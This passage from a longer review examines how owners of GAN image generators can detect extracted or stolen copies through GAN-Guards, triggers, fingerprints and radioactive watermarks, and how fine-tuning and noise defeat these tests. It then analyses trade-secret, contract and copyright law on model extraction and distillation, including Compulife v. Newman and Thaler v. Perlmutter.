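6. Collect 1,000 images from the suspect and count how many the classifier labels "stolen". If the share is above 90%, conclude that the suspect is a copy.

The owner needs only the suspect's images and keeps the classifier secret.

### Results on four suspects

In the main experiment, Hu and Pang divided 60,000 face photographs from FFHQ into three equal parts and trained the target, an SNGAN, on the first. They compared GAN-Guards with the trigger and fingerprint methods, applying a 90% threshold to all three. The classifier had not been trained on any of the suspect models except the one with stolen weights, which are identical to the target's.

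| Suspect | Correct answer | GAN-Guards | Trigger | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Copy | Copy | Copy | Copy |
| Extracted copy | Copy | Copy | Honest | Honest |
| Independent model, other photographs | Honest | Honest | Honest | Honest |
| Independent model, same photographs, different random seed | Honest | Honest | Copy | Copy |

GAN-Guards also recognized copies that used PGGAN and StyleGAN, although it was trained only on an SNGAN copy. The other two methods missed these copies. *Ownership Protection of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Hu and Pang, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports equally good results for GAN-Guards with an SNGAN trained on churches and a StyleGAN trained on faces.

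The false accusations in the last row may result from how the suspect was trained. An honest developer who trained an SNGAN on the same photographs would normally have no reason to add the owner's trigger or fingerprint. But the preprint lists a different FID for this suspect in each test: 17.15 for GAN-Guards, 20.63 for the trigger and 29.13 for the fingerprint. A single unmarked model would have had the same FID each time, so Hu and Pang seem to have retrained the suspect with each owner's mark. If so, the tests correctly found a mark.

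This situation is far-fetched for the trigger, because the honest developer would have to use the owner's secret loss function. It is more realistic for the fingerprint, since an owner might release the marked photographs and someone else might train on them. The test would then show where the training data came from, not that someone copied the generator.

The 90% threshold may also understate the strength of the fingerprint. Under Yu and colleagues' rule, fewer than one unmarked image in a million should match by chance. Even 100 matches among a suspect's 1,000 images would therefore be strong evidence of a connection, but the suspect would score only 10%. This calculation assumes that the decoder gives random bits for unmarked images, which an owner would first need to check on images from many unrelated generators.

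### What protection costs in image quality

GAN-Guards leaves the target unchanged, so its target's FID is the baseline for an unmarked SNGAN. On the FFHQ faces, Hu and Pang measured an FID of 20.27 for that target, 20.13 with the trigger and 26.41 with the fingerprint.

Yu and colleagues had found much smaller losses in image quality. Their fingerprint raised PGGAN's FID on CelebA faces from 14.09 to 14.38, and the largest increase in any of their tests was 3.75. Image size may explain some of the difference. Yu and colleagues used CelebA images of 128 by 128 pixels, while Hu and Pang hid the same 100 bits in images with a quarter as many pixels.

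GAN-Guards has a less obvious drawback: it needs an independent model trained on similar but separate images. If the owner sets aside part of a dataset to train that model, less remains for the target. An SNGAN trained on 60,000 CelebA faces for one of the GAN-Guards tests had an FID of 11.62, compared with 7.60 for the SNGAN that Hu and Pang trained on the full collection of about 200,000 in their extraction study. An owner who can find separate photographs elsewhere can use the whole dataset for the target, but still has to train two additional GANs.

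### Copies of copies

Hu and Pang also applied GAN-Guards and the fingerprint test to their chain of SNGAN copies, using 1,000 images from each of the four generations. GAN-Guards' score stayed near 100%, while the fingerprint's score fell with every generation.

The falling score shows that some images from the first copy still carried the fingerprint, although too few to pass the threshold. Each round of training seems to remove part of the fingerprint. Hu and Pang also copied the fingerprinted SNGAN with a PGGAN. The fidelity distance was only 1.80, but the fingerprint test missed that copy too. FID compares general visual features, so a copy can be very faithful by FID without reproducing a faint pattern.

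GAN-Guards did well on the fourth generation of copies even though errors build up from copy to copy. This may be because SNGAN copies tend to exaggerate the target's errors. If the classifier learned to recognize this exaggeration from the first copy, later copies could be even easier to spot.

### Using the target's discriminator

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *What can Discriminator do?*, use the target's own discriminator instead of a new classifier. Most of the discriminator serves to turn an image into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. After training the GAN, the owner adjusts this part so that most of the target's images land inside a small ball with centre c and radius R. The score of an image x is

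s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖² − R²

where φ(x) is the image's point. Images outside the ball have positive scores. A discriminator often loses useful detail late in training, so Huang and colleagues add a loss that rewards it for estimating the latent code behind each generated image.

To test a suspect generator, the owner compares the scores of 500 images from the suspect with the scores of images from the target. The owner then computes the AUC, which here is the probability that a random suspect image lies farther from the centre than a random target image. An AUC of 50% means the scores don't separate the two groups. Huang and colleagues claim ownership if the AUC is below 60%.

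Two identical generators scored below 53% in the main tests, and generators trained on different photographs scored above 75%. But generators that differed only in their random seed scored around 60%, almost exactly at the cut-off. The test could therefore easily produce a false positive for an honest developer who used the same design and photographs.

Hu and Pang compared this method with GAN-Guards on CelebA. It identified stolen weights but was less confident about extracted copies, and it had trouble when the suspect added noise to its images. However, they converted the AUC into a confidence score:

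confidence = 1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

Hu and Pang then required a confidence of 90%, which means an AUC of at most 55%. Huang and colleagues' cut-off of 60% corresponds to a confidence of 80%. In Huang and colleagues' tests, adding noise to a stolen generator's images gave an AUC of 56.41%, which is low enough to identify the generator as a copy under their cut-off but not under Hu and Pang's. The comparison therefore makes the older method look worse at detecting stolen generators, though the stricter threshold also protects honest developers from false accusations.

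The target's image quality also differed greatly between the two methods, with an FID of 44.45 for Huang and colleagues' method and 11.62 for GAN-Guards. Hu and Pang say the added loss makes training unstable, while Huang and colleagues report that it doesn't reduce quality. The two targets came from different code, so running Huang and colleagues' code with and without the added loss would be a better comparison.

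### Attempts to evade GAN-Guards

A thief might offer slightly worse images to hide their origin. Hu and Pang tried two attacks of this kind. In the first, the thief uses a version of the copy from earlier in training, when its images were worse. They tested versions from eight stages, with fidelity distances from about 22 down to 2, and GAN-Guards labelled more than 98% of the images "stolen" at every stage.

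In the second case, the thief alters the finished images with a combination of noise, filtering, blur and JPEG compression. Hu and Pang tried three strengths and considered the images almost unusable at the highest. The scores fell as the strength increased, but GAN-Guards still recognized every copy.

The fingerprint was more sensitive to noise. Hu and Pang found that it failed, even on stolen weights, after they added Gaussian noise with a strength of 0.01, which they describe as a variance. Yu and colleagues had reported that it survives noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.05. The results may be compatible, because a variance of 0.01 is a standard deviation of 0.1, twice Yu and colleagues' limit if both used the same pixel scale.

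Neither of Hu and Pang's attacks involves training the copy to evade the classifier. A thief who knows how GAN-Guards works could try this by building a similar classifier and training the copy to make images that the classifier labels "honest". Those images might not fool the owner's secret classifier, just as Szyller and colleagues' adversarial noise fooled one discriminator but not another.

### Fine-tuning defeats all three tests

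A much simpler attack worked. Hu and Pang took the stolen weights and the extracted copy and continued training both on new photographs from the same collection. GAN-Guards then gave these scores, according to the preprint:

| Target | Stolen weights, fine-tuned | Extracted copy, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| SNGAN, faces | 40.1% | 28.0% |
| SNGAN, churches | 50.5% | 46.4% |
| StyleGAN, faces | 35.9% | 49.4% |

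All six are far below 90%. The trigger and the fingerprint both scored 0% on the SNGAN trained on faces.

Hu and Pang fine-tuned on the same part of the dataset they had used to train the honest model on "other photographs". With enough fine-tuning, a stolen generator should come to resemble that honest model, and its images may then hold little evidence of its origin. Hu and Pang write that this raises the question of where ownership of a GAN ends. The thief may still have benefited, since pretraining usually gives a better generator for the same number of photographs. The preprint doesn't report the quality of the fine-tuned models, so it isn't clear how much the thief gained in these cases.

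Ong and colleagues had reported the opposite result for their trigger. After they fine-tuned a DCGAN, its logo still matched the intended one with an SSIM of 0.96, down from 0.97. They may have fine-tuned for less time or on images closer to the original ones. The signature in the weights also survived with no bit errors. An owner who can inspect the suspect's weights might therefore still identify a stolen file after fine-tuning, but this check doesn't help with an extracted copy.

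Huang and colleagues did not test fine-tuning because it requires a discriminator, which the owner keeps secret. This assumption is reasonable if the thief took only the generator. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning with a trained generator and a new discriminator gave worse results than training from scratch. But an attacker who extracts a copy trains a discriminator along with it and can use both for fine-tuning.

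Hu and Pang (2025) report that supplementary tests, including some on "transfer learning attacks", all showed excellent performance, which seems to conflict with the fine-tuning result. In their 2021 paper, transfer learning meant fine-tuning a copied bedroom generator on real photographs of other rooms, which is very similar to the attack that defeated GAN-Guards. They could instead mean an attack that starts from a public GAN and fine-tunes it on the target's images. That copy would learn from the target last, so it should be easier to recognize. They don't specify which attack they mean in the main text, and they still list fine-tuning as an unsolved problem in their conclusion.

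### Copies that move towards the training data

In these tests, Hu and Pang used only copies made by the basic attack, which is designed for fidelity. Copies made by accuracy extraction should be harder to recognize, because they are meant to match the training data's distribution p_r, as is a model trained independently on the same photographs. If both matched p_r exactly, no test based on images alone could tell them apart.

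GAN-Guards recognized the StyleGAN copy of the SNGAN target even though the copy was almost as close to the training data as the target itself. However, that copy had learned only from the target's images. An accuracy attacker may also train on real photographs, which resembles the fine-tuning that brought GAN-Guards' scores below 51%. The effect might be weaker because the attacker would keep using some of the target's images.

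The fingerprint could behave differently because the target's discriminator learned that real images contain the hidden pattern. An attacker who uses the discriminator to filter images might unintentionally favour those with the clearest fingerprint. Adding photographs without the pattern would instead weaken the fingerprint.

### Watermarks that survive training

Researchers call a watermark radioactive if a second model trained on marked images also produces marked images. *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (2025) defines this for image generators and assumes the owner no longer has the images used to train the second model.

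*BitMark* (2025) marks autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece, by slightly changing the coarse and fine features of every image. The mark carried over to a second model of the same design. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in 99.7% of cases.

*BitMark* notes that watermarks for diffusion models had lacked this property. *SERUM* (2026) reports the first one that has it. The researchers fine-tuned other diffusion models on marked images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, again with a false-alarm rate of 1%:

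| Second model | What the fine-tuning changed | Mark detected |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | A small set of added weights | 52.30% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | All weights | 77.12% |
| SANA | All weights | 96.76% |

Even the lowest rate could be useful. If it applies to single images, about 520 of 1,000 images from a copy would trigger the detector, compared with about 10 of 1,000 from an unrelated model.

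*RaMark* (2026), a watermarking method for generated tables of data, argues that existing table watermarks disappear when someone trains a new model on the marked data because they aren't part of the distribution the new model learns. *RaMark* instead adds a wave-like relationship between columns of numbers. An attacker can remove it only by making the copied data less like the original, and therefore less useful. Like the existing table watermarks, the trigger for GANs fails because it isn't part of p_g.

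These studies don't include GANs. *BitMark* and *SERUM* fine-tuned models that could already generate images, while Hu and Pang trained their copies from scratch. The marks would also have to remain detectable after further training on unmarked photographs, the attack that made the GAN tests fail.

### What a match can prove

A high GAN-Guards score is statistical evidence that a suspect's images resemble those of the target and its copy more than those of one independent model. With 1,000 images, a score near 90% would typically vary by only about one percentage point between samples. The greater uncertainty is how independent models in general would score.

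In their preprint, Hu and Pang tested GAN-Guards on six suspect generators that were not copies, across three targets, and it flagged none of them as copies. With so few models, the true rate of false accusations could still be as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level. The six may include only five different models, because the one trained on other face photographs has the same FID, 17.84, in the SNGAN and StyleGAN tests. All the images were 64 by 64 pixels, and all the results come from the researchers who proposed the method.

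The suspect generators that weren't copies had also all been trained on real photographs, while the classifier's "stolen" examples included images from a model trained on generated ones. The classifier might therefore have learned to recognize signs of training on generated images, whichever generator they came from. Hu and Pang could have checked this by testing a copy of somebody else's generator. If GAN-Guards labelled it as a copy of the owner's target, the owner would be accusing someone who hadn't copied that target. This risk matters more now that developers often train on generated images.

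A match also does not show who copied whom. A thief could build a GAN-Guards classifier in the same way, by treating the copy as the "target", extracting a second copy from it and training an independent model. That classifier would probably label the owner's images "stolen", since they resemble the thief's. To use a match as evidence in court, the owner would also need dated training records or logs of the suspect's queries.

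## Whether copying a model through its outputs is unlawful taking

An owner who proves that a rival's generator is a copy still has to show that the copying was unlawful, which depends largely on how the rival made it. A rival who hacks a server or bribes an employee to get the weights file has taken something the owner kept secret, while one who trains a new GAN on the target's images has used only what the owner gave to customers or the public.

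Rebuilding a GAN's generator from its images is harder to classify under trade-secret law than taking the model file, which is a familiar kind of case. The most useful precedent for rebuilding is a Florida dispute over insurance quotes.

### What counts as a trade secret

Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* (2026) say that AI companies rely on trade-secret suits partly because other intellectual property law gives them little protection. In the United States, the main definitions are in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021). Almost any business or technical information can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions:

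- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- It has economic value because other people don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

A GAN's weights easily meet both conditions if the owner keeps them private, but images the owner has handed out do not. The generator's learned behaviour, meaning the range of images it makes and how often it makes each kind, is a less clear case. The owner has never published a description of it, but Hu and Pang estimated that collecting enough images to imitate it would cost an attacker $73.50. A copier could argue that behaviour this cheap to discover is "readily ascertainable". The owner would reply that this is true only if collecting images for that purpose is proper.

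Misappropriation means acquiring a secret by improper means, or using or disclosing it without consent in certain circumstances. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breaking a duty of secrecy, and espionage. They don't include reverse engineering, independent derivation or any other lawful means. Independent derivation protects a developer who trained a similar GAN on similar photographs without using the owner's model.

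Even in an ordinary theft case, the owner has to connect the secret to the defendant. In June 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against OpenAI, which concerned former xAI employees rather than model outputs. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, the complaint gave no plausible grounds for believing that OpenAI had knowingly received or used xAI's secrets through those employees.

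The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 similarly defines a trade secret as information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and is subject to reasonable steps to protect it. The directive allows people to observe, study, take apart or test a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession, but a contract can restrict this freedom. Acquiring a secret by conduct contrary to honest commercial practices is also unlawful. A customer who copies a GAN through an interface could therefore have a weaker defence if the terms forbid reverse engineering.

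### Is model extraction reverse engineering?

*Reverse Engineering* (2017), a section of the American Bar Association's handbook on the law of economic espionage, describes reverse engineering as examining an item to discover how it works and to make "a duplicate or superior product" without access to the plans. It adds that every state's trade-secret law permits this, even if the item was made using trade secrets.

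Model extraction fits this description quite well. The attacker examines images, never sees the weights, and tries to build either a duplicate of the generator (fidelity) or a model whose output is closer to the real data (accuracy). In the usual example, an engineer buys a machine and takes it apart, whereas the customer of an image service never possesses the generator. The owner can still argue that customers have permission to request images but not to investigate the system that makes them.

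The attacker also needs lawful access. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses* quotes a statement from the congressional debate on the criminal trade-secret law. According to that statement, reverse engineering should be allowed when someone lawfully gained access to a secret and can replicate it without violating copyright, patent or the trade-secret law.

The reverse engineering defence protects only people who actually reverse engineered the secret. In *Telerate v. Caro*, a 1988 decision cited in the manual, the court asked whether the defendant needed improper means to get the secret, not whether someone could have deduced it. A thief who took a GAN's weights therefore couldn't escape liability by showing that an extraction attack would have produced an equally good generator.

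### Compulife v. Newman

Compulife, a Florida software company, compares life insurance prices. It keeps an encrypted database of rates, including some that insurers supply before publishing them. Anyone could enter details such as an age and a state on a public website and get free quotes calculated from these rates. There was no limit on the number of quotes, and visitors didn't have to accept any terms.

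Compulife's competitors used a program to send more than 800,000 requests in four days, then put the resulting quotes on their own websites. Compulife sued, and the case reached the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit twice. One of the defendants then asked the Supreme Court to review the case. Diaz, Colomar Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, set out his arguments and reprint the appeals court's opinions.

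The trial judge rejected the trade-secret claim over the scraped quotes because each quote was public. In 2020, the appeals court ruled that this was an error. It reasoned that although a single quote wasn't a secret, taking enough of them would eventually amount to misappropriating the secret database behind them. Otherwise, the court said, the law would give no real protection to compilations.

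The court also held that the method could be improper even though the quotes were public. Compulife had given the world permission to take "as many quotes as is humanly possible", but a program can take far more. The court compared this with *DuPont v. Christopher*, a 1970 case in which photographers flew over a chemical plant and took pictures that could reveal a secret process. The photography was improper even though the photographers had broken no aviation rules and DuPont had left the plant open to view from above.

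The 2020 opinion ordered a new trial on whether Compulife's competitors had acted improperly and whether they had taken enough of the database. Compulife won that trial. The court found that the defendants had taken between 3 million and 43.5 million quotes, and it awarded about $184,000 in compensation and $368,000 in punitive damages. The appeals court upheld the result in 2024.

The 2024 opinion does not ban all scraping, the automated collection of data from websites. The court wrote that scraping "may be perfectly legitimate" and that much of the internet depends on it. It stressed that the defendants had also copied the order of Compulife's code, without which their requests would have failed, and called their behaviour deceptive.

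Nobody knew what share of Compulife's database the defendants had taken. The court accepted that the amount was enough because Compulife had lost revenue and customers while its quotes kept appearing on the defendants' site.

Diaz and colleagues object that the federal statute excludes every "lawful means of acquisition", so a court shouldn't call conduct improper if no law forbids it. They also argue that any web scraper has to match the format of the site's requests. That is a reasonable argument against treating the copied order as deception, since a program that sends requests in the wrong format gets no answer.

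The defendants never argued that they had reverse engineered the database. The 2020 opinion mentions this in a footnote and leaves the question open, so *Compulife* doesn't settle whether someone who copies a GAN could use reverse engineering as a defence.

### From insurance quotes to 50,000 images

The comparison with a GAN is strongest on the point that public pieces can together reveal a secret. Hu and Pang trained a close copy of a generator from 50,000 generated faces, although a single face reveals very little about the generator. An owner could argue that the whole batch reveals the generator's behaviour, just as millions of quotes revealed the rates.

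But a quote is calculated directly from the stored rates, so enough quotes reproduce part of the database. A copied GAN, however, has different weights from the target's, so the owner would have to persuade a court that the secret includes the distribution of images, p_g, as well as the file that produces it. The argument is easier for the logistic regressions that Tramèr and colleagues copied, because solving the equations for those models reveals the secret weights themselves.

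It is also hard to say how much of a generator someone has taken. Compulife's database has a limited number of entries, but a GAN can make a practically unlimited number of images, so 50,000 images aren't a meaningful share of its output. A court could instead consider the fidelity distance or, as in *Compulife*, the owner's lost business.

The 2020 opinion considered manual collection unlikely ever to be improper, so reasoning based on what is humanly possible gives a GAN's owner little help against attacks that need few images. If each request takes ten seconds by hand, one person would need more than a year of full-time work to make the 800,000 requests sent to Compulife. Saving 50,000 images would take about 139 hours, or three and a half working weeks, and collecting the hundred images needed for the two-stage attack would take about 17 minutes.

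The attacker's behaviour may matter more than the number of images. Someone who downloads a gallery the owner published has done nothing like the aerial photography. A customer who pays for 50,000 images through one account, under their own name, also has a fairly strong defence. Someone who opens fifty accounts under false names to get around a limit is in a worse position, because the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means.

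A model's owner may also have a claim under anti-hacking law if the interface requires a login. Compulife lost its claim under Florida's statute because that law protects only computers behind a technological access barrier, and Compulife hadn't shown that there was one. Many image services require a password or an access key, which might count as such a barrier. The claim would be strongest against someone who broke in, since a paying customer has permission to use the service.

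### What terms of service can forbid

A model's owner can use a contract to forbid conduct that trade-secret law allows. AI companies' terms commonly prohibit customers from using outputs to train competing models. A customer who accepts such a term and then trains a copy violates it, whether or not the generator's behaviour is a trade secret.

Terms bind a customer only if the customer knew about them or had a fair chance to notice them. In *Cvent v. Eventbrite* (2010), a company that helped customers find venues for events sued a competitor that had scraped its site. Diaz and colleagues report that the court held that the terms gave no meaningful protection because the site didn't display them where a reasonable user would notice them. An account holder who has to tick a box accepting the terms before requesting an image would find it harder to claim not to have noticed them.

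Someone who never accepted the terms isn't bound by them. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), ProCD sold a telephone directory on disc with a licence that limited the consumer version to non-commercial use. Zeidenberg bought it and resold the listings online. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit enforced the licence against him, but observed that it wouldn't bind a person who found the disc in the street.

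An attacker who collects a hundred published images from a model owner's gallery may never have agreed to a contract. The same is true of a developer who downloads a dataset like ShareGPT-4o-Image without having an OpenAI account. OpenAI's terms might bind the people who collected the images, but they don't automatically apply to everyone who later downloads the dataset.

### When copyright law displaces a contract

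The US Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Contract law is state law, so a customer can argue that the Act overrides a contractual ban on copying images because the ban would create a private copyright. This argument could be particularly useful if the images have no copyright.

In *ProCD*, the court rejected the argument that copyright law overrode the licence. It didn't consider contract rights equivalent to copyright, because a copyright restricts everyone, while a contract restricts only the people who agreed to it. ProCD could therefore enforce its licence even though its telephone listings probably had no copyright.

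The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit reached a different result in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics but doesn't own the copyright in the songs, accused Google of breaching the site's terms by displaying its transcriptions in search results. Genius had marked some lyrics with a hidden pattern of straight and curly apostrophes, and the same pattern appeared on Google. The court still upheld the dismissal of the contract claim, because enforcing a promise not to reproduce the lyrics was too similar to enforcing a copyright.

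Like the apostrophes, a fingerprint that owners put in their images can show where material came from, but the owners still need a legal right that the copying violated.

A ban on training a competing model falls between these two cases. It restricts what customers do with the images rather than whether they may save them, and copyright law doesn't in itself forbid competing with the owner. But training requires making copies, so a court that followed *Genius* might see the ban as a restriction on copying. An owner relying on contract has a better chance with a term that specifically mentions competing models than with a general ban on reproducing images.

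Displacement affects only state law, so it doesn't block a claim under the federal trade-secret statute.

### The disputes over distillation

Companies have accused others of copying their language models by training new models on the outputs, a practice called distillation. The legal problem is similar for GANs because in both cases customers receive the outputs while the weights stay private.

In a February 2026 memo to a House of Representatives committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling American models. Yusuf Mahmood, who described the memo in testimony to the committee that April, said such distillation violates the American companies' terms of service.

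Also in February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning and grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding and computer vision |
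| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. The evidence therefore comes from the accuser. In its post, Anthropic accuses the companies of breaching its terms of service and its rules on where customers may use Claude, but doesn't mention a lawsuit.

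Anthropic also calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", since developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to competitors using the method without permission. In a trade-secret case, the alleged false accounts could count as misrepresentation. But Anthropic would still have to identify a secret, and it had given the model's answers to customers. It might have a better case over the reasoning traces that it says Moonshot tried to reconstruct, if it had kept those from customers.

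The US government has supported the companies' complaints but has not settled the legal question. In April 2026, ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported on a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused China and other foreign actors of distillation campaigns. He warned that they could undercut American companies with cheaper products.

Members of Congress have proposed at least two bills. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress in mid-November to pass one of them, H.R. 8283. The other, more modest bill would have the federal standards agency, NIST, help companies counter distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

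The government could also restrict the companies' access to American technology by putting them on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. In June, according to Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, a government panel had approved listing DeepSeek, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had listed no company over distillation and had issued no comprehensive policy on the practice.

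A photo caption in Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs* (November 2026) describes distillation as "not illegal". This is a fair description of the method in general, but a company could still break a contract or use improper means to get the outputs. None of these accounts reports a court ruling on whether training on a rival's outputs is unlawful.

### Does it matter whether the copy is faithful or accurate?

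Trade-secret law doesn't distinguish between fidelity extraction and accuracy extraction, but the two goals could affect different parts of an owner's case. This is analysis rather than settled law.

A faithful copy gives better evidence of its source because it repeats the target's mistakes. In the copyright discussion of the 2020 *Compulife* opinion, the court noted that the defendants' code treated New York as two separate jurisdictions, an oddity that was already obsolete when they copied it. An independent programmer would have had little reason to include it. Similarly, a generator that produces the same distorted faces as the target, at the same unusual rate, is unlikely to have learned them from real photographs.

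An accurate copy has fewer of the original model's mistakes and is harder to distinguish from an independently trained model. But it may harm the owner more, because it takes more of the value of the training data and gives customers who want realistic images less reason to pay for the original. In *Compulife*, lost business helped to show that the defendants had taken enough of the database, so an owner could use the same kind of evidence against an accurate copy.

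Improving a copy wouldn't necessarily make it lawful. The 2020 opinion defines "use" broadly, as any exploitation of a secret that is likely to injure its owner or enrich the defendant. If a court decided that someone had misappropriated a generator of bedroom images, fine-tuning it on kitchen images could count as further use, even if GAN-Guards no longer recognized the result.

Hu and Pang's filtering attack, which aims for accuracy, requires the target's discriminator. An attacker who stole that secret file would give the owner an ordinary trade-secret claim, even if training on the generated images was lawful.

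## Copyright in generated images, model weights and training images

A copyright claim depends on what the attacker reproduced, whereas a trade-secret or contract claim depends largely on how the attacker got the target's images. Copyright could protect the images the target generates, its weights, or the photographs its developer used for training. None of the cases below concerns an extracted GAN, so applying them to one takes some inference.

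### Who is the author of a generated face?

In the United States, only a human can be the author of a copyrighted work. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, and named his AI system as its author. The US Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. The court pointed out that the Copyright Act assumes human authors throughout. For example, the Act usually ties the length of copyright to the author's life, and it gives certain rights to the author's surviving spouse and children. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

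*Thaler* doesn't settle how much a person has to contribute. Thaler also argued that he was the author himself, because he had built and used the system, but he raised this too late for the court to consider it. In its January 2025 report on copyrightability, the Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then available, writing a prompt doesn't give a person enough control over the picture to be its author. People can still have copyright in their own work if it remains visible in the output, and in the creative way they select, arrange or change generated material.

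A customer of a face generator usually has even less control over the image than someone who writes a prompt, because a computer draws the latent code at random and the customer sees the face only afterwards. The owner chose the training photographs and the network's design, but not the face. Under the US rule, most random GAN outputs therefore probably have no author. An attacker who saves 50,000 of them to train a copy of the generator would reproduce nothing that copyright protects, unless some of the images closely match real photographs.

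In 2023, the Copyright Office accepted copyright in the text and arrangement of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with AI-generated pictures, but not in the individual pictures. An owner who carefully chose a hundred generated faces for a gallery might likewise have copyright in the selection. Saving the whole gallery could infringe that copyright, but a generator trained on the faces wouldn't reproduce the selection.

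UK law is more favourable to the owner. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a computer-generated work with no human author can have copyright for 50 years. The law treats the person who made the necessary arrangements for creating the work as its author. For a GAN, this could be the owner who trained it or the customer who requested the image. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), the High Court decided that the designer of a video game, not the player, was the author of the images on screen. By analogy, the owner has the better claim to a face generated from a random code.

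If the target model's owner holds copyright in its generated images, an attacker who saves them in the UK to train a rival model may infringe that copyright. The UK exception for computer analysis of copyrighted works covers only non-commercial research. But the owner's claim is uncertain, because the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 also requires a work to be original, and courts now usually look for an author's own creative choices. An image without a human author seems unlikely to pass that test. The government also consulted in 2024 and 2025 on abolishing copyright protection for computer-generated works that have no human author.

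### When the input is someone's photograph

An image-translation GAN transforms an existing picture, which may be under copyright. A photograph sharpened by the GAN is still recognizably the same photograph, and the photographer's rights continue to apply. An anime version of a portrait may keep enough of the original's composition to count as an adaptation.

This gives rights to the photographer rather than to the filter's owner. An attacker who uploads their own photographs could train a copy of the filter on the results without infringing anyone's copyright in the photographs. If the attacker uploads thousands of photographs from the internet, the photographers could object both to the uploads and to the copying of the results. Under the US rule, the filter's owner would probably have no copyright claim in either case, because the owner contributed no human-made expression to the particular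 image. Copyright also doesn't protect style, so a copy of the filter doesn't infringe merely by producing images in Monet's style.

In the United States, an attacker who copied protected images could argue that training was fair use, a defence that depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. Copying to compete makes the defence harder to establish. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports on an appeals court ruling against a legal research startup in a dispute over content from Westlaw, a legal database. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but lawyers expect litigants in generative AI cases to test the ruling's reasoning soon.

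### Are the weights a protected work?

A generator's weights could arguably be protected as a computer program. US law defines a program as a set of statements or instructions that a computer uses to bring about a result, and the weights determine which image the generator produces. Developers also make many choices that affect the weights, including the training images, the architecture and the loss function. Copyright already protects machine code, even though a compiler produces it automatically from the code that a programmer writes.

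However, the comparison with machine code is weak. A compiler translates something a person wrote, while nobody writes an earlier version of the weights. The training process finds them through many small adjustments, and the developer couldn't have predicted any of the numbers. The cost of training doesn't strengthen the claim to copyright either. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to protect the listings in a telephone directory, regardless of how much work had gone into compiling them. The claim may be stronger in the UK, where the owner could argue that the weights are a computer-generated work.

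Even if copyright protects weights, it would do little against extraction. An extracted copy has different weights from the target's and may have different layers. It reproduces what the target does, and copyright in a program doesn't cover the program's functionality. The EU's Court of Justice held this in *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), where a company had studied a rival's statistics software and written its own program with the same functions. The US Copyright Act similarly excludes systems and methods of operation.

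An attacker who copies a very simple model can reproduce its weights, as Tramèr and colleagues did with logistic regressions. But a given logistic regression has only one set of weights that gives the right probabilities for every input, which leaves little room for the creative choices that copyright protects.

Copyright in weights would matter most against someone who steals the file. GAN-Guards no longer recognized stolen generators after fine-tuning, but the thief would still have started by copying the file exactly. An owner who could use server logs or other records to prove this copying wouldn't need to rely on the images.

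### The EU database right

The European Union also gives database makers a separate right, which lasts 15 years and doesn't depend on creativity. A maker who has invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents can stop others from taking a substantial part of them. Only makers with a sufficient connection to the EU qualify.

A model's weights are unlikely to count as a database, because a database consists of independent items that a user can look up individually. A collection of generated images fits that description better, but it may still not be protected. In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), the Court of Justice held that only investment in finding and collecting existing data counts towards protection, not investment in creating data. The cost of training a GAN to create faces would therefore probably not count.

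The database right best fits a collection of training photographs. The basic attack takes none of these photographs, but an attacker who obtains a tenth of them without permission, as in Hu and Pang's attack for improving accuracy, may have taken a substantial part of the collection. Getty Images included a database claim in its UK suit against Stability AI, but according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, that claim ended when Getty dropped its claims about training.

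### When does a model contain its training images?

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich gave different answers to this question. The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. Getty, a photo agency, accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK, so it could not rely on the copying done during training. It argued instead that anyone who downloaded the model's weights in the UK was importing an "infringing copy" of its photographs.

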